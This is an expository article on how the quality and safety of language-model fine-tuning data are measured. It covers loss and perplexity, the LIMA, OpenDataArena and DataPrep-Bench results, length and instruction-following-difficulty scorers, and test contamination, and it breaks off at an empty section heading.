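# Measuring the quality and safety of supervised fine-tuning data for language models

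## What fine-tuning data is, and what "quality" and "safety" mean for it

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train an existing language model further on examples of how it should respond. Each example pairs one request ("What is the capital of Tanzania?") with one response ("Dodoma."). The model before this training is called the base model. Its developers have usually already trained it to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, so it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. Fine-tuning on a thousand to a million examples teaches it to do so.

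The examples affect what the finished model can do, how it phrases its answers and which requests it refuses. Developers therefore want to know whether a set of examples is good and whether it is safe, preferably before they pay for the training. Both words have two meanings here, and a measurement of one meaning can fail to answer the other. Responses are also hard to check because most requests have no trusted reference, meaning an answer known to be right.

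### The training step

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In fine-tuning, the training program feeds in the request and response together, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the response, and adjusts the model's parameters so that those probabilities rise. The number it tries to reduce is the loss. In the notation of *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open fine-tuning datasets, slightly simplified:

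$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the request and response joined together, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. The mask $m_j$ equals 1 for response tokens and 0 for request tokens, because the model is meant to answer requests, not write them. The request still affects the probability of every response token, because it is part of $t_{<j}$.

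Suppose the response "Dodoma." consists of three tokens: the name, the full stop and a marker that ends the response. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The negative natural logarithms are 1.609, 0.105 and 0.051, which sum to a loss of 1.766. If training raises the first probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.667. The loss doesn't depend on whether the response is true, so training on a response that named the wrong city would have made that city more probable in the same way.

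Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. In the example it falls from $e^{1.766/3} \approx 1.80$ to $e^{0.667/3} \approx 1.25$. A perplexity of 1.80 corresponds roughly to choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probability to the tokens in the text.

A comparison between two datasets is fair only if the loss works the same way for both. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares training on bare answers with training on worked solutions to Bangla maths problems, masks the request in both conditions because a difference in scores might otherwise come from the mask. Differences in how the loss is averaged can also distort a comparison. In a batch of one three-token response and one 300-token response, the short one carries about 1% of the weight if the program averages over tokens, but half if it averages over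 examples. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced most of the gap between models trained with their own code and models trained elsewhere to this detail. Masking the request is usual but not universal. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and its fine-tuning loss covers request tokens too.

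### Where the examples come from

The cheapest way to get fine-tuning examples is to generate them with a stronger model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made the *Alpaca* dataset by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples from a set of 175 that people had written. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500. The model they fine-tuned on this data wrote well but sometimes got facts wrong. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after the city had lost that status.

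According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), nearly 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks, in 40 countries, wrote Dolly's 15,000 pairs without using ChatGPT. The pairs cover tasks such as brainstorming, classification and summarisation, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. OpenOrca takes questions from FLAN, a compilation of classical language-processing tasks, and pairs them with new answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

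The Tülu 3 dataset draws on all of these sources. Its 939,344 requests include some written by expert annotators and volunteers, some from logged conversations between real users and GPT-4, a large share of FLAN, and maths and coding problems that a model wrote on request. Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing response if a person or a leading model had written it, and had GPT-4o replace it if it came from a weaker model. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, but it did more than any other dataset to draw attention to data quality.

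### LIMA and the turn to quality

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the responses of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other models on 300 test requests. They preferred LIMA's responses more often than those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and judged them equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases.

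Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of well-made examples should be enough. Smaller experiments were consistent with this. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style scored half a point higher than one fine-tuned on 2,000 unfiltered examples, when ChatGPT graded helpfulness on a six-point scale. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not raise the score further.

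That is good evidence that a thousand examples can produce responses people like. It is weaker evidence that those responses are correct, since the crowd workers and ChatGPT judged which responses were better or more helpful without an answer key. The idea was still influential. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a literature on picking high-quality subsets out of larger datasets, and Roitman's 2026 textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has a section on data quality headed "The LIMA Principle".

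### Two meanings of quality, two of safety

Content quality is how correct, helpful and clear an example is to a reader, regardless of how training on it affects a model. Training utility is how much a model improves on chosen tests after training on the data. Papers use "quality" to mean either one. In *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024) reviewed a dozen selection methods, some of which take quality labels from the dataset itself, some from another model's preferences, and some of which estimate each example's effect on the trained model. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explicitly use "quality" to mean training utility.

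Data that reads well does not always improve the model trained on it. LIMA's wikiHow articles were carefully moderated and well written, but every request drawn from them was a "how to" question, and a model trained on 2,000 of these examples did worse than one trained on the more varied Stack Exchange data. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two websites differ in more ways than variety. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on Dolly alone and then on Dolly plus synthetic examples for a field such as law or medicine. The added data often lowered scores in that field, which they think scoring the surface text would have missed. A reader may also find a curt answer like "Dodoma." unhelpful, even though it suits a model that will be tested on short factual answers.

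Training utility, too, can only be measured against a specified set of tests. When Lambert and colleagues removed the maths data from the Tülu 3 mix, their 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed, going from 62.1 to 62.2.

The same distinction applies to safety. Harmful content means examples whose text breaks a stated safety policy, such as a response with instructions for a crime. The safety effect of a dataset is the change in a model's unsafe behaviour that training on it causes. About 111,000 of the requests in Tülu 3 concern safety or cases where the model should not comply, and many of them ask for something harmful. A filter that removed every example with an alarming request would delete much of this data. When Lambert and colleagues left this data out of training,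 the average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Conversely, fine-tuning on data that looks entirely harmless can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Measuring how fine-tuning affects a model's safety requires testing the model before training as well as after. Zhou and colleagues included 13 examples in LIMA that partly or fully refuse a toxic or malicious request, and found that the trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests. Without a result for the same model trained without those 13 examples, we can't tell how much they contributed to the 80%.

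### One example or a whole dataset

A scorer is any function that gives data a number meant to express its quality. Some scorers rate one example at a time, and others rate a dataset as a whole. Liang and colleagues point out that people often rate a dataset by averaging the scores of its examples, which can mislead. For instance, three copies of an excellent example, each scored 5, have a higher average than three different examples scored 5, 4 and 4 (5 versus 4.33), even though the copies all teach a model the same thing.

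The value of an example depends on the rest of the dataset. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the researchers rated only 45.2% of the model's responses in live conversations as excellent. After they added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained from the base model, the figure rose to 76.1%. Adding 30 dialogues to a dataset that already had many would be unlikely to have the same effect, even if their text were just as good. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin et al., 2025) accordingly divides assessment methods into those for quality, diversity and importance.

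### Six constructed examples

The six examples below are invented for illustration. Each of three requests appears with two responses, so the examples in each pair differ only in the response.

| Example | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and concise | What is the capital of Tanzania? | Dodoma. |
| 2. Fluent and wrong | What is the capital of Tanzania? | The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, a busy port on the Indian Ocean and the country's largest city. |
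| 3. Vague | What should I pack for a day's walk in the hills? | That depends on many factors. Bring whatever you think you will need, and be prepared for different conditions. |
| 4. Harmful, complied with | A request for help with a serious violent crime | Usable instructions, clearly written |
| 5. Harmful, refused | The same request as in example 4 | A short refusal that gives the reason |
| 6. Bare list | What should I pack for a day's walk in the hills? | Water, map, rain jacket, food, torch, first-aid kit |

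Example 1 has no fault, so a measurement should accept it. A scorer that rewards length will wrongly reject it and favour example 2. Perplexity may also favour example 2 if the base model already tends to answer Dar es Salaam. Only a check against a trusted reference, or a judge who knows the answer, catches the error in example 2. Either is easy to arrange for a question about a capital city.

Example 3 passes a fact-check because it makes hardly any claims that could be false. A person or a judge model (a language model prompted to grade responses) would mark it down if told to grade helpfulness, but may pass it if told to grade only accuracy.

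Quality and safety conflict in examples 4 and 5. A judge grading responses for helpfulness and clarity could give example 4 a high grade and example 5 a low one. A harmful-content filter that checks only requests cannot tell the two examples apart. It must also check the responses against a written policy.

Example 6 answers the question and breaks no policy, though a reader might prefer a full sentence. Reading one such list does not reveal whether training on several thousand of them would make a model terse or change what it refuses. Finding out requires training a model on them and testing it before and after.

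### Validation, proxy and test sets

Many of these measurements compare data with a target set of examples. A validation set is a small, trusted set that serves as the target when someone scores, weights or selects training data. A proxy set is a public dataset that stands in for the target when the test data can't be used for this purpose. For instance, Liang and colleagues use ReasonMed, a public collection of medical reasoning data, as a proxy for their medical tests. A test set contains questions that are kept out of all training and selection and used only for the final measurement.

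Zhou and colleagues set aside 50 development requests for LIMA and used them much like a validation set, to decide when to stop training. Perplexity would have been easier to use, but it was misleading. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses also rose. The researchers therefore read responses to the 50 requests and chose when to stop by hand.

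Overlap between any of these sets makes the result unreliable. If test questions appear in the training data, which is called contamination, the model can score well by reproducing answers it was trained on. If they appear in the validation set, the selection favours whatever suits those questions, and the final score is no longer a good measure of performance on new ones. If a proxy set shares examples with a candidate dataset, the candidate will look well matched to the target merely because it contains the same text.

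Lambert and colleagues checked training data for contamination by looking for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in test questions. They counted a question as matched if more than half of its tokens were in runs shared with a single training example, and a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the questions in any test. Cleaning one maths dataset removed 11.3% of it. They also split their tests into a development suite, which guided their choices, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not look at while building the models. The unseen suite has no safety tests, so the safety figures of 93.1 and 74.7 both come from tests they had consulted during development.

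String matching finds little besides copied text. For LIMA, one group of authors wrote the training and development requests and another wrote most of the test requests, to keep the two sets separate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that shared assumptions are visible in the data.

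## Measuring a dataset by training on it

The most direct way to measure a dataset's training utility is to train a model on it and test the model. Only the test questions need trusted answers, so this works even when most of the training responses have no trusted reference. It requires a full training run for each dataset, so researchers look for scores that predict the outcome with less compute. The result is specific to the base model, training settings and tests used.

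### The procedure

1. Choose a base model.
2. Fix the recipe, meaning the settings of the training program, such as how strongly each step changes the model and how many times the program goes through the data.
3. Fix the tests and the way of grading answers.
4. Test the base model before any fine-tuning.
5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on one dataset and nothing else.
6. Test the trained copy. Report its score and its gain, which is that score minus the base model's score.
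7. Go back to the untouched base model for the next dataset.

Two earlier projects judged data in a similar way. To compare methods of filtering large text corpora, DataComp-LM trains models on the filtered text and measures their performance. DataPerf runs leaderboards for selecting, debugging and cleaning several kinds of data.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenDataArena*, applied the procedure to over 120 public fine-tuning datasets with about 40 million examples in total. They favoured recent datasets popular on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The three base models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The work took more than 600 training runs.

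They used 22 tests: nine in maths, four in programming, four of general ability and five of reasoning, including science questions. For the programming tests, the grading software runs the model's code. For most of the others, a verifier model (a language model trained to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer) grades the response.

Results differed most between datasets in maths and programming, while scores on general tests were similar. Qwen2.5 scored around 35 on average after training on maths datasets released in 2023, and around 56 after training on those released in the third quarter of 2025. Programming datasets showed no comparable improvement.

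A report should include both the score and the gain because they can rank results differently. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large collection of mostly maths and programming problems, came first in maths on both Qwen2.5 and Llama. It raised Llama's average by 58.5 points, from 16.0 to 74.5, and Qwen2.5's by 37.7 points, to 77.4. Llama gained more but finished lower because it started lower.

Gains can be compared only within one set of results. The figures above imply that Qwen2.5 averaged 39.7 in maths before fine-tuning. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports an average of 26.2 for the same model, so the two averages evidently come from different tests or settings.

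### What the fixed choices hide

Cai and colleagues write that everything except the dataset stays constant, but their table of settings lists two training recipes, one for ordinary data and one for data with long step-by-step reasoning. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, was ten times as high for long-reasoning data on Qwen2.5 (0.00005 against 0.000005) and one and a half times as high on Llama. The ordinary recipe cut off texts after 4,096 tokens, and the long-reasoning recipe after 32,768.

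Having two recipes is sensible, since a long solution cut at 4,096 tokens could lose its final answer. But when a long-reasoning dataset outscores an ordinary one, part of the difference may come from the learning rate. Using one rate for everything would not fully solve the problem, because a rate that suits one dataset may be too high or too low for another. A researcher could instead try several rates for each dataset, pick the best on a validation set and compare the datasets at their best rates, though this requires several training runs per dataset.

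The number of epochs, or passes through the data, raises a similar problem. Every OpenDataArena run used three epochs, and the ordinary recipe updates the model once per 128 examples. Three passes over 1,000 examples give about 24 updates, while three passes over Tülu 3's 939,344 examples give about 22,000. A small dataset may do badly because it has too few examples or because the model has had too little training on them, and comparing datasets at a fixed number of epochs can't separate the two causes. LIMA instead chose when to stop training by reading the model's responses.

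Dataset size also varies, from 800 examples to 1.25 million among the datasets whose sizes the paper lists. Comparing whole datasets shows which one produces the best model, but not which has better examples. To compare the examples, a researcher would draw equally large random samples from each dataset, though this loses the variety that a large dataset may offer.

Finally, the random seed determines the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds give slightly different models. Suppose models trained on dataset A score 46.0, 44.8 and 46.9 with three seeds, and models trained on dataset B score 45.2, 46.4 and 44.9. A's average is higher, 45.9 against 45.5, but the gap of 0.4 is much smaller than the 2.1 points between A's best and worst runs. With only one run on each, either dataset could have come out ahead. Cai and colleagues do not report how much their scores vary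 between training seeds. They average eight attempts on each of five maths contests, which reduces the random variation in a model's answers but not the variation between training runs, so small differences in rank on such a leaderboard mean little.

### Gain per example, and the results for LIMA and LIMO

To compare datasets of different sizes, Cai and colleagues define data efficiency as the gain divided by the number of examples:

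$$DE_{i,M} = \frac{S^{\text{SFT}}_{i,M} - S^{\text{base}}_{M}}{|D_i|}$$

Here $S^{\text{base}}_{M}$ is the score of base model $M$, $S^{\text{SFT}}_{i,M}$ is its score after fine-tuning on dataset $D_i$, and $|D_i|$ is the number of examples in that dataset. The two datasets below are invented.

| Dataset | Examples | Base score | Score after training | Gain | Gain per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
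| Small | 1,000 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Large | 200,000 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.1 |

The small dataset is 40 times as efficient, but the model trained on it scores 16 points lower. The ratio also does not predict how a model trained on a larger version of the small dataset would score, because the added examples may repeat what the earlier ones contained.

The formula counts examples, but training cost depends more on tokens. If examples average 10,000 tokens in the small dataset and 500 in the large one, the datasets contain 10 million and 100 million tokens. The gains per million tokens are 0.4 and 0.2, so the small dataset's advantage shrinks from a factor of 40 to a factor of 2.

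The measure is also misleading when training lowers the score. A loss of one point from 1,000 examples gives −0.001, while a loss of ten points from 200,000 gives −0.00005, so the more damaging dataset gets the higher value. Cai and colleagues omit datasets without a positive efficiency from their plots.

LIMA, with its 1,000 examples, and LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long worked solutions, were among the most efficient datasets, but models trained on them often had lower final scores than models trained on larger, well-made collections. Training Llama on LIMO lowered its maths score below the base model's. Cai and colleagues conclude that a weaker model needs more examples, with some redundancy, before its training becomes stable, and they recommend datasets that are moderately efficient and large enough.

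Llama's weakness may not be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues found that training on LIMO also lowered the stronger Qwen2.5's average score across nine maths tests, from 26.2 to 25.2. Scores rose sharply on the two easier tests, from 80.0 to 92.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 50.2 to 66.8 on MATH-500. Scores fell on most of the harder tests, including from 20.0 to 5.4 on the BRUMO 2025 contest. Gains and losses can offset each other in an average, so a report should also give the separate test scores. Both papers used only three epochs, so LIMO might also have done better with more passes.

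These findings don't contradict the original LIMA result, which was based on people's preferences and a 65-billion-parameter model. The OpenDataArena tests mostly measure whether answers are correct, and they use models about an eighth of that size.

### Whether a ranking carries over to another model

Cai and colleagues describe their aim as measuring the "intrinsic value" of datasets. If a dataset had such a value, a ranking made with one base model should roughly hold for another. They checked this by ranking 23 datasets on Qwen2.5 and again on Qwen3, and computing Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists:

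$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets and $d_i$ is the difference between dataset $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. In maths, the squared differences add up to 198, so $\rho = 1 - 1188/12144 = 0.902$. In general tasks, they add up to 2,678, so $\rho = -0.323$.

| Domain | Rank correlation, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
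|---|---|
| Maths | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
| General | −0.323 |
| Overall | 0.440 |

The maths rankings were almost the same on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with the same six datasets in the top six places. On general tasks, however, a dataset called math-gpt-4o ranked first on Qwen2.5 and twentieth on Qwen3. Cai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 had already learned what general datasets offer, so further training on them helped little or did some harm.

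The negative correlation of −0.32 does not establish that good datasets for one model are bad for the other. With 23 datasets and no real relation between the lists, chance alone would produce a correlation further than about 0.41 from zero roughly one time in twenty. The correlations for science, code and general tasks are all closer to zero than that, so they are compatible with no relation. General scores were also bunched together, so small random differences could move a dataset many places in the ranking.

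The training recipe may have contributed too. Although Cai and colleagues describe the settings for the two models as identical, they list only the long-reasoning recipe for Qwen3. If they used it for every dataset, they trained Qwen3 on the datasets with ordinary responses at ten times the learning rate they used for Qwen2.5. The changes in the general ranking would fit this explanation, since several long-reasoning datasets rose steeply while several older collections with shorter responses fell. They could also be due to the saturation that Cai and colleagues propose, and retraining Qwen3 on the ordinary datasets at the lower rate would help separate the two effects.

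Both models in this test also belong to the same family. Cai and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama and found that science datasets that were efficient for one often did not bring similar gains for the other.

So a dataset's training utility depends on the base model, recipe and tests. Someone choosing maths data for a Qwen model could reasonably shortlist datasets from the leaderboard. For other domains, they would need to repeat the comparison on their own model.

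### Tracing ancestry to find contamination

A dataset can also rank highly because it contains the test questions. This may not be clear from its documentation, because developers often build new datasets by rewriting older ones, merging them or giving them new answers.

Cai and colleagues built software that traces this ancestry. Language-model agents read a dataset's description on Hugging Face, along with any papers, code repositories and blog posts it links to. For each source they identify, they record the passage that supports the link and a confidence level. They leave out datasets mentioned only for comparison. The software then repeats the process for each source, and people review the doubtful links. Starting from 70 leading datasets, it found 411 datasets joined by 941 links. Maths datasets had the deepest ancestry, with up to eleven levels.

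The tracing turned up two clear cases of contamination:

- Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of maths problems, draws on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level maths.
- DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset, a collection of programming problems, includes version 5 of the LiveCodeBench programming test.

Both are among OpenDataArena's own 22 tests. Developers who build on either collection can unknowingly copy the test questions into their own datasets. Cai and colleagues warn that this undermines leaderboards, but they don't describe removing test questions from the training data before ranking it.

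A link in a family tree is a reason to check for contamination, not proof of it. MATH and GSM8K often appear among the ancestors of other datasets, but both include a separate training portion that developers may legitimately use. A family tree with no suspicious links doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either, because the agents can only find sources that someone wrote down.

The next check is to compare the training texts with the test texts. Gao and colleagues started with 11.4 million maths problems from highly ranked datasets, removed exact duplicates, and then removed problems that shared runs of words with any of nine maths tests, which left 4.3 million. They do not report how many problems were removed for matching a test, so the 62% reduction is not a contamination rate. This kind of matching misses reworded or translated test problems. Finding those requires a search for similar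 meaning, and then a person or a judge model to compare the candidate pairs.

A researcher who discovers after training that some test questions match the training data can still estimate how much this affected the score by grading the matched and unmatched questions separately. Suppose that 40 of 200 test questions also appear in the training data. The base model gets 18 of these 40 right and 72 of the other 160, or 45% in total. After fine-tuning, the model gets 36 of the 40 and 80 of the 160, or 58% in total. The apparent gain is 13 points, but the score on the unmatched questions rose only 5 points, from 45% to 50%.

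Including recent contests among the tests also gives some protection against test questions appearing in the dataset. A dataset published in 2024 can't contain problems from a contest held in February 2025. The base model is a separate concern, since it may already have been trained on older test questions.

Tests can leak into a dataset through the choice of sources, even after copied questions are removed. Gao and colleagues used the OpenDataArena leaderboard to choose the sources for a new maths dataset. The dataset gave the best averages in their comparison, 64.1 on Qwen2.5 and 68.8 on Qwen3. But they report results on the same nine maths tests that OpenDataArena lists, so the tests had already influenced which data went in, as a validation set would.

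### Measuring methods of producing data

In DataPrep-Bench, Liang and colleagues use the train-and-test procedure to compare ways of making data. Each method turns the same source texts, mostly textbooks, into questions and answers for six domains. The researchers then fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs together with Dolly's 15,000 examples. They measure gains against the same models fine-tuned on Dolly alone, whereas OpenDataArena measures gains against the base model without fine-tuning.

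They tested twelve methods. Two are fixed pipelines designed by experts, and three simply prompt a language model with text from the books. The other seven are agents, programs in which a language model works through the books in many steps and can check its own output. The table shows how many of the twelve raised the average score in each domain.

| Domain | Methods that raised Qwen2.5's score | Methods that raised Llama's score |
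|---|---|---|
| Maths | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| General | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Finance | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Law | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Medicine | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Science | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Across the 144 combinations of method, domain and model, the added data lowered the score in 84, raised it in 58 and made no difference in two. Some losses were large. On Llama's general test, even the best method scored 52.9, compared with 67.1 for training on Dolly alone.

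Liang and colleagues attribute the losses to the synthetic data, since nothing else differs between the conditions. But the data could lower scores through wrong answers, an unsuitable style or sheer volume. The researchers set no limit on how much each method could produce, and the number of examples for a domain ranged from 249 to 352,663. One pipeline generated 331,366 science examples, which left Dolly with about 4% of the training mix, and Llama's science score fell from 13.2 to 3.1. Volume can't explain every loss, though, because an agent that generated only 2,547 science examples lowered Qwen2.5's score from 27.9 to 19.8. Comparing equal-sized samples from each method would help separate the causes.

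The best-known gain came from an agent that Liang and colleagues designed themselves. They gave it reusable instructions, with rules for the format, coverage and filtering of its output. Its data raised Llama's finance score by 19.1 points, from 15.1 to 34.2. They describe this as the largest gain in finance, but in their results, one of the pipelines gained 21.4 points, and every other method gained at least 12.3. On Qwen2.5, the same agent's data lowered the finance score from 57.8 to 55.5.

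A different agent produced only 249 finance examples, yet Llama's score still rose by 15.2 points, four-fifths of the gain from the specially instructed agent's 106,401 examples. The 249 examples seem unlikely to contain most of the financial knowledge in the larger set. More plausibly, Llama trained on Dolly alone often failed to answer in the form that the tests required. That model scored 12.6 on CPA-KQA, a multiple-choice finance test, where guessing would give about 25 if each question has four options. Measuring how often each model answers in a usable form would show how much of the gain is new knowledge.

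Averages across small tests can mislead in a similar way. The best maths average on Qwen2.5 was 25.5, compared with 23.6 for Dolly alone, but scores rose on three of the seven tests and fell on the other four, including GSM8K and MATH-500. One of the rises, from 0 to 3.3 on the AIME 2024 contest, came from one more correct answer out of 30.

### What the two benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark, as published, measures how a dataset affects a model's safety. Cai and colleagues reviewed the datasets' content for safety before including them, but none of their 22 tests checks whether the trained model refuses harmful requests. They planned to add tracks for safety and preference data, but in June 2026 OpenDataArena's Hugging Face page listed newer work only on combined image and text data, finance and ancestry tracing, with no safety track. DataPrep-Bench's six domains don't include safety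 either. A dataset could therefore rank first on either benchmark even if training on it made the model more willing to help with a crime.

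## Scoring examples by length, loss and variety

The least compute-intensive scorers count tokens, use the probabilities a model assigns to a response, or measure how much the examples differ from one another. Researchers use them to choose training examples. Because these scorers need no trusted reference, they work on any dataset but can't establish whether an answer is correct.

### Response length

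The simplest scorer is the number of tokens in the response:

$$s(x, y) = T$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response and $T$ is the response's length. Detail and padding raise the score equally. In the constructed set, the score ranks the instructions for a violent crime above the short refusal.

Selecting examples by length worked well in an influential early test. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons against Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also beat models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so examples that a judge model scored as mediocre were very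 useful for training.

Judge models often prefer longer answers, which could explain the result. To check, Zhao and colleagues made the rival Alpaca models write at least 150 tokens per answer, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. Forcing a model to keep writing may make it ramble, so a second check is more convincing. In it, they prompted models based on Mistral-7B to write answers of similar length, and the preference remained. People told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on long examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71% of 425 comparisons.

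LIMA did better than the longest examples on some tests. On tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers, the base model averaged 53.1. Training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9, while training on the longest examples added only about one point. With the larger Llama-2-13B, LIMA also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

Length is a confound in every later comparison of scorers. A thousand responses of 400 tokens contain 400,000 tokens of training text, while a thousand of 60 tokens contain only 60,000. Models trained on long responses also tend to write longer answers, which the judge may prefer. A scorer that merely correlates with length can therefore look useful. Zhao and colleagues recommend the longest responses as a default baseline for new methods. A stricter test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring examples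 of the same length.

### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Perplexity, $\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = e^{L(y \mid x)}$, where $L$ is the average loss per response token, can also be used to score examples if the same fixed model computes it for all of them. Keeping low-perplexity examples favours text that the model already expects, including stock phrases and common misconceptions. If researchers keep high-perplexity examples instead, they get more unfamiliar material, but also more typing errors and responses attached to the wrong request.

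A response may have high perplexity because its text is unusual or because the request is hard to follow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to separate the two with a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD). They compute the average loss on the response twice, once with the request in front of it and once without, and divide:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

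A low value means the request makes the response much easier to predict. A value near 1 means the request hardly helps, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of a difficult and therefore useful example. They discard examples above 1, where the request makes the response harder to predict, because the request and response probably don't belong together. They then keep the highest-scoring examples among the rest.

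Later papers mostly use a ratio of perplexities instead:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = e^{L(y \mid x) - L(y)}$$

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) use this form. The same examples exceed 1 under both forms, but the two can rank the rest differently, as these invented cases show.

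| Case | Loss with request | Loss without request | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Selecting by IFD score would choose A if the score is computed from losses and B if it is computed from perplexities. A paper that reports IFD scores should therefore state which form it used.

In the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B for one pass over 1,000 varied Alpaca examples to give it some practice in answering requests. They used that model to score the whole dataset, then trained a fresh model on the top 5%. Three people compared its answers to 100 requests with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. By majority vote, it won on 49 and lost on 26. It also averaged 52.1 on four standard tests, compared with 50.2 for the model trained on all the data, mainly because it scored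 53.9 rather than 42.7 on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did worse on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, scoring 36.5 rather than 41.7.

IFD scores short, correct answers too low. In the earlier calculation, "Dodoma." had an average loss of 0.59 with its request. Suppose that its loss without the request is 3.84, because no earlier text helps predict the name. The ratio of perplexities is then $e^{0.59-3.84} \approx 0.04$, so the selection would reject the example. A vague response such as "That depends on many factors" could follow almost any request, so the request does little to help predict it and the score may be close to 1.

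The score may also rise with response length. Suppose a request lowers the total loss on a 20-token response by 6, mostly by making the first few tokens easier to predict. The average reduction is 0.3 per token, so the ratio of perplexities is 0.74. If a 200-token response gets the same total reduction, the average is 0.03 and the ratio is 0.97. Selecting for high IFD could therefore partly mean selecting long responses.

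### Scoring with a small model

IFD requires two passes of a model over every example, which is slow when the model is large. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues computed the scores with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, without further training. They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on the selected examples. GPT-2 scored examples about 20 times as fast as LLaMA2-7B.

This works only if a small model and a large one rank examples similarly. Perplexities differed widely between models, but IFD scores fell in a similar range. The rank correlation between GPT-2's and LLaMA2-7B's IFD scores was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, and 0.80 on WizardLM, a dataset of requests that a language model had made more complex.

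The selected subsets agreed much less. When the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, was selected using scores from GPT-2 and then from LLaMA2-7B, only 28% of the selections were the same, compared with 5% expected by chance. On the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, a larger version of GPT-2 had a higher rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B, but the overlap in the top 5% was smaller, at 18% compared with 24%. The correlation covers the whole dataset, whereas selection depends only on the top of the ranking.

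Even so, GPT-4 rated the models trained on GPT-2's selections above those trained on the full datasets, at selection sizes of 5%, 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a weak model can be used to select useful examples for a strong one. The result also suggests that many different subsets of Alpaca would do about equally well, so success with one subset doesn't mean that the scorer found the best examples.

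### Informative tokens and neighbouring examples

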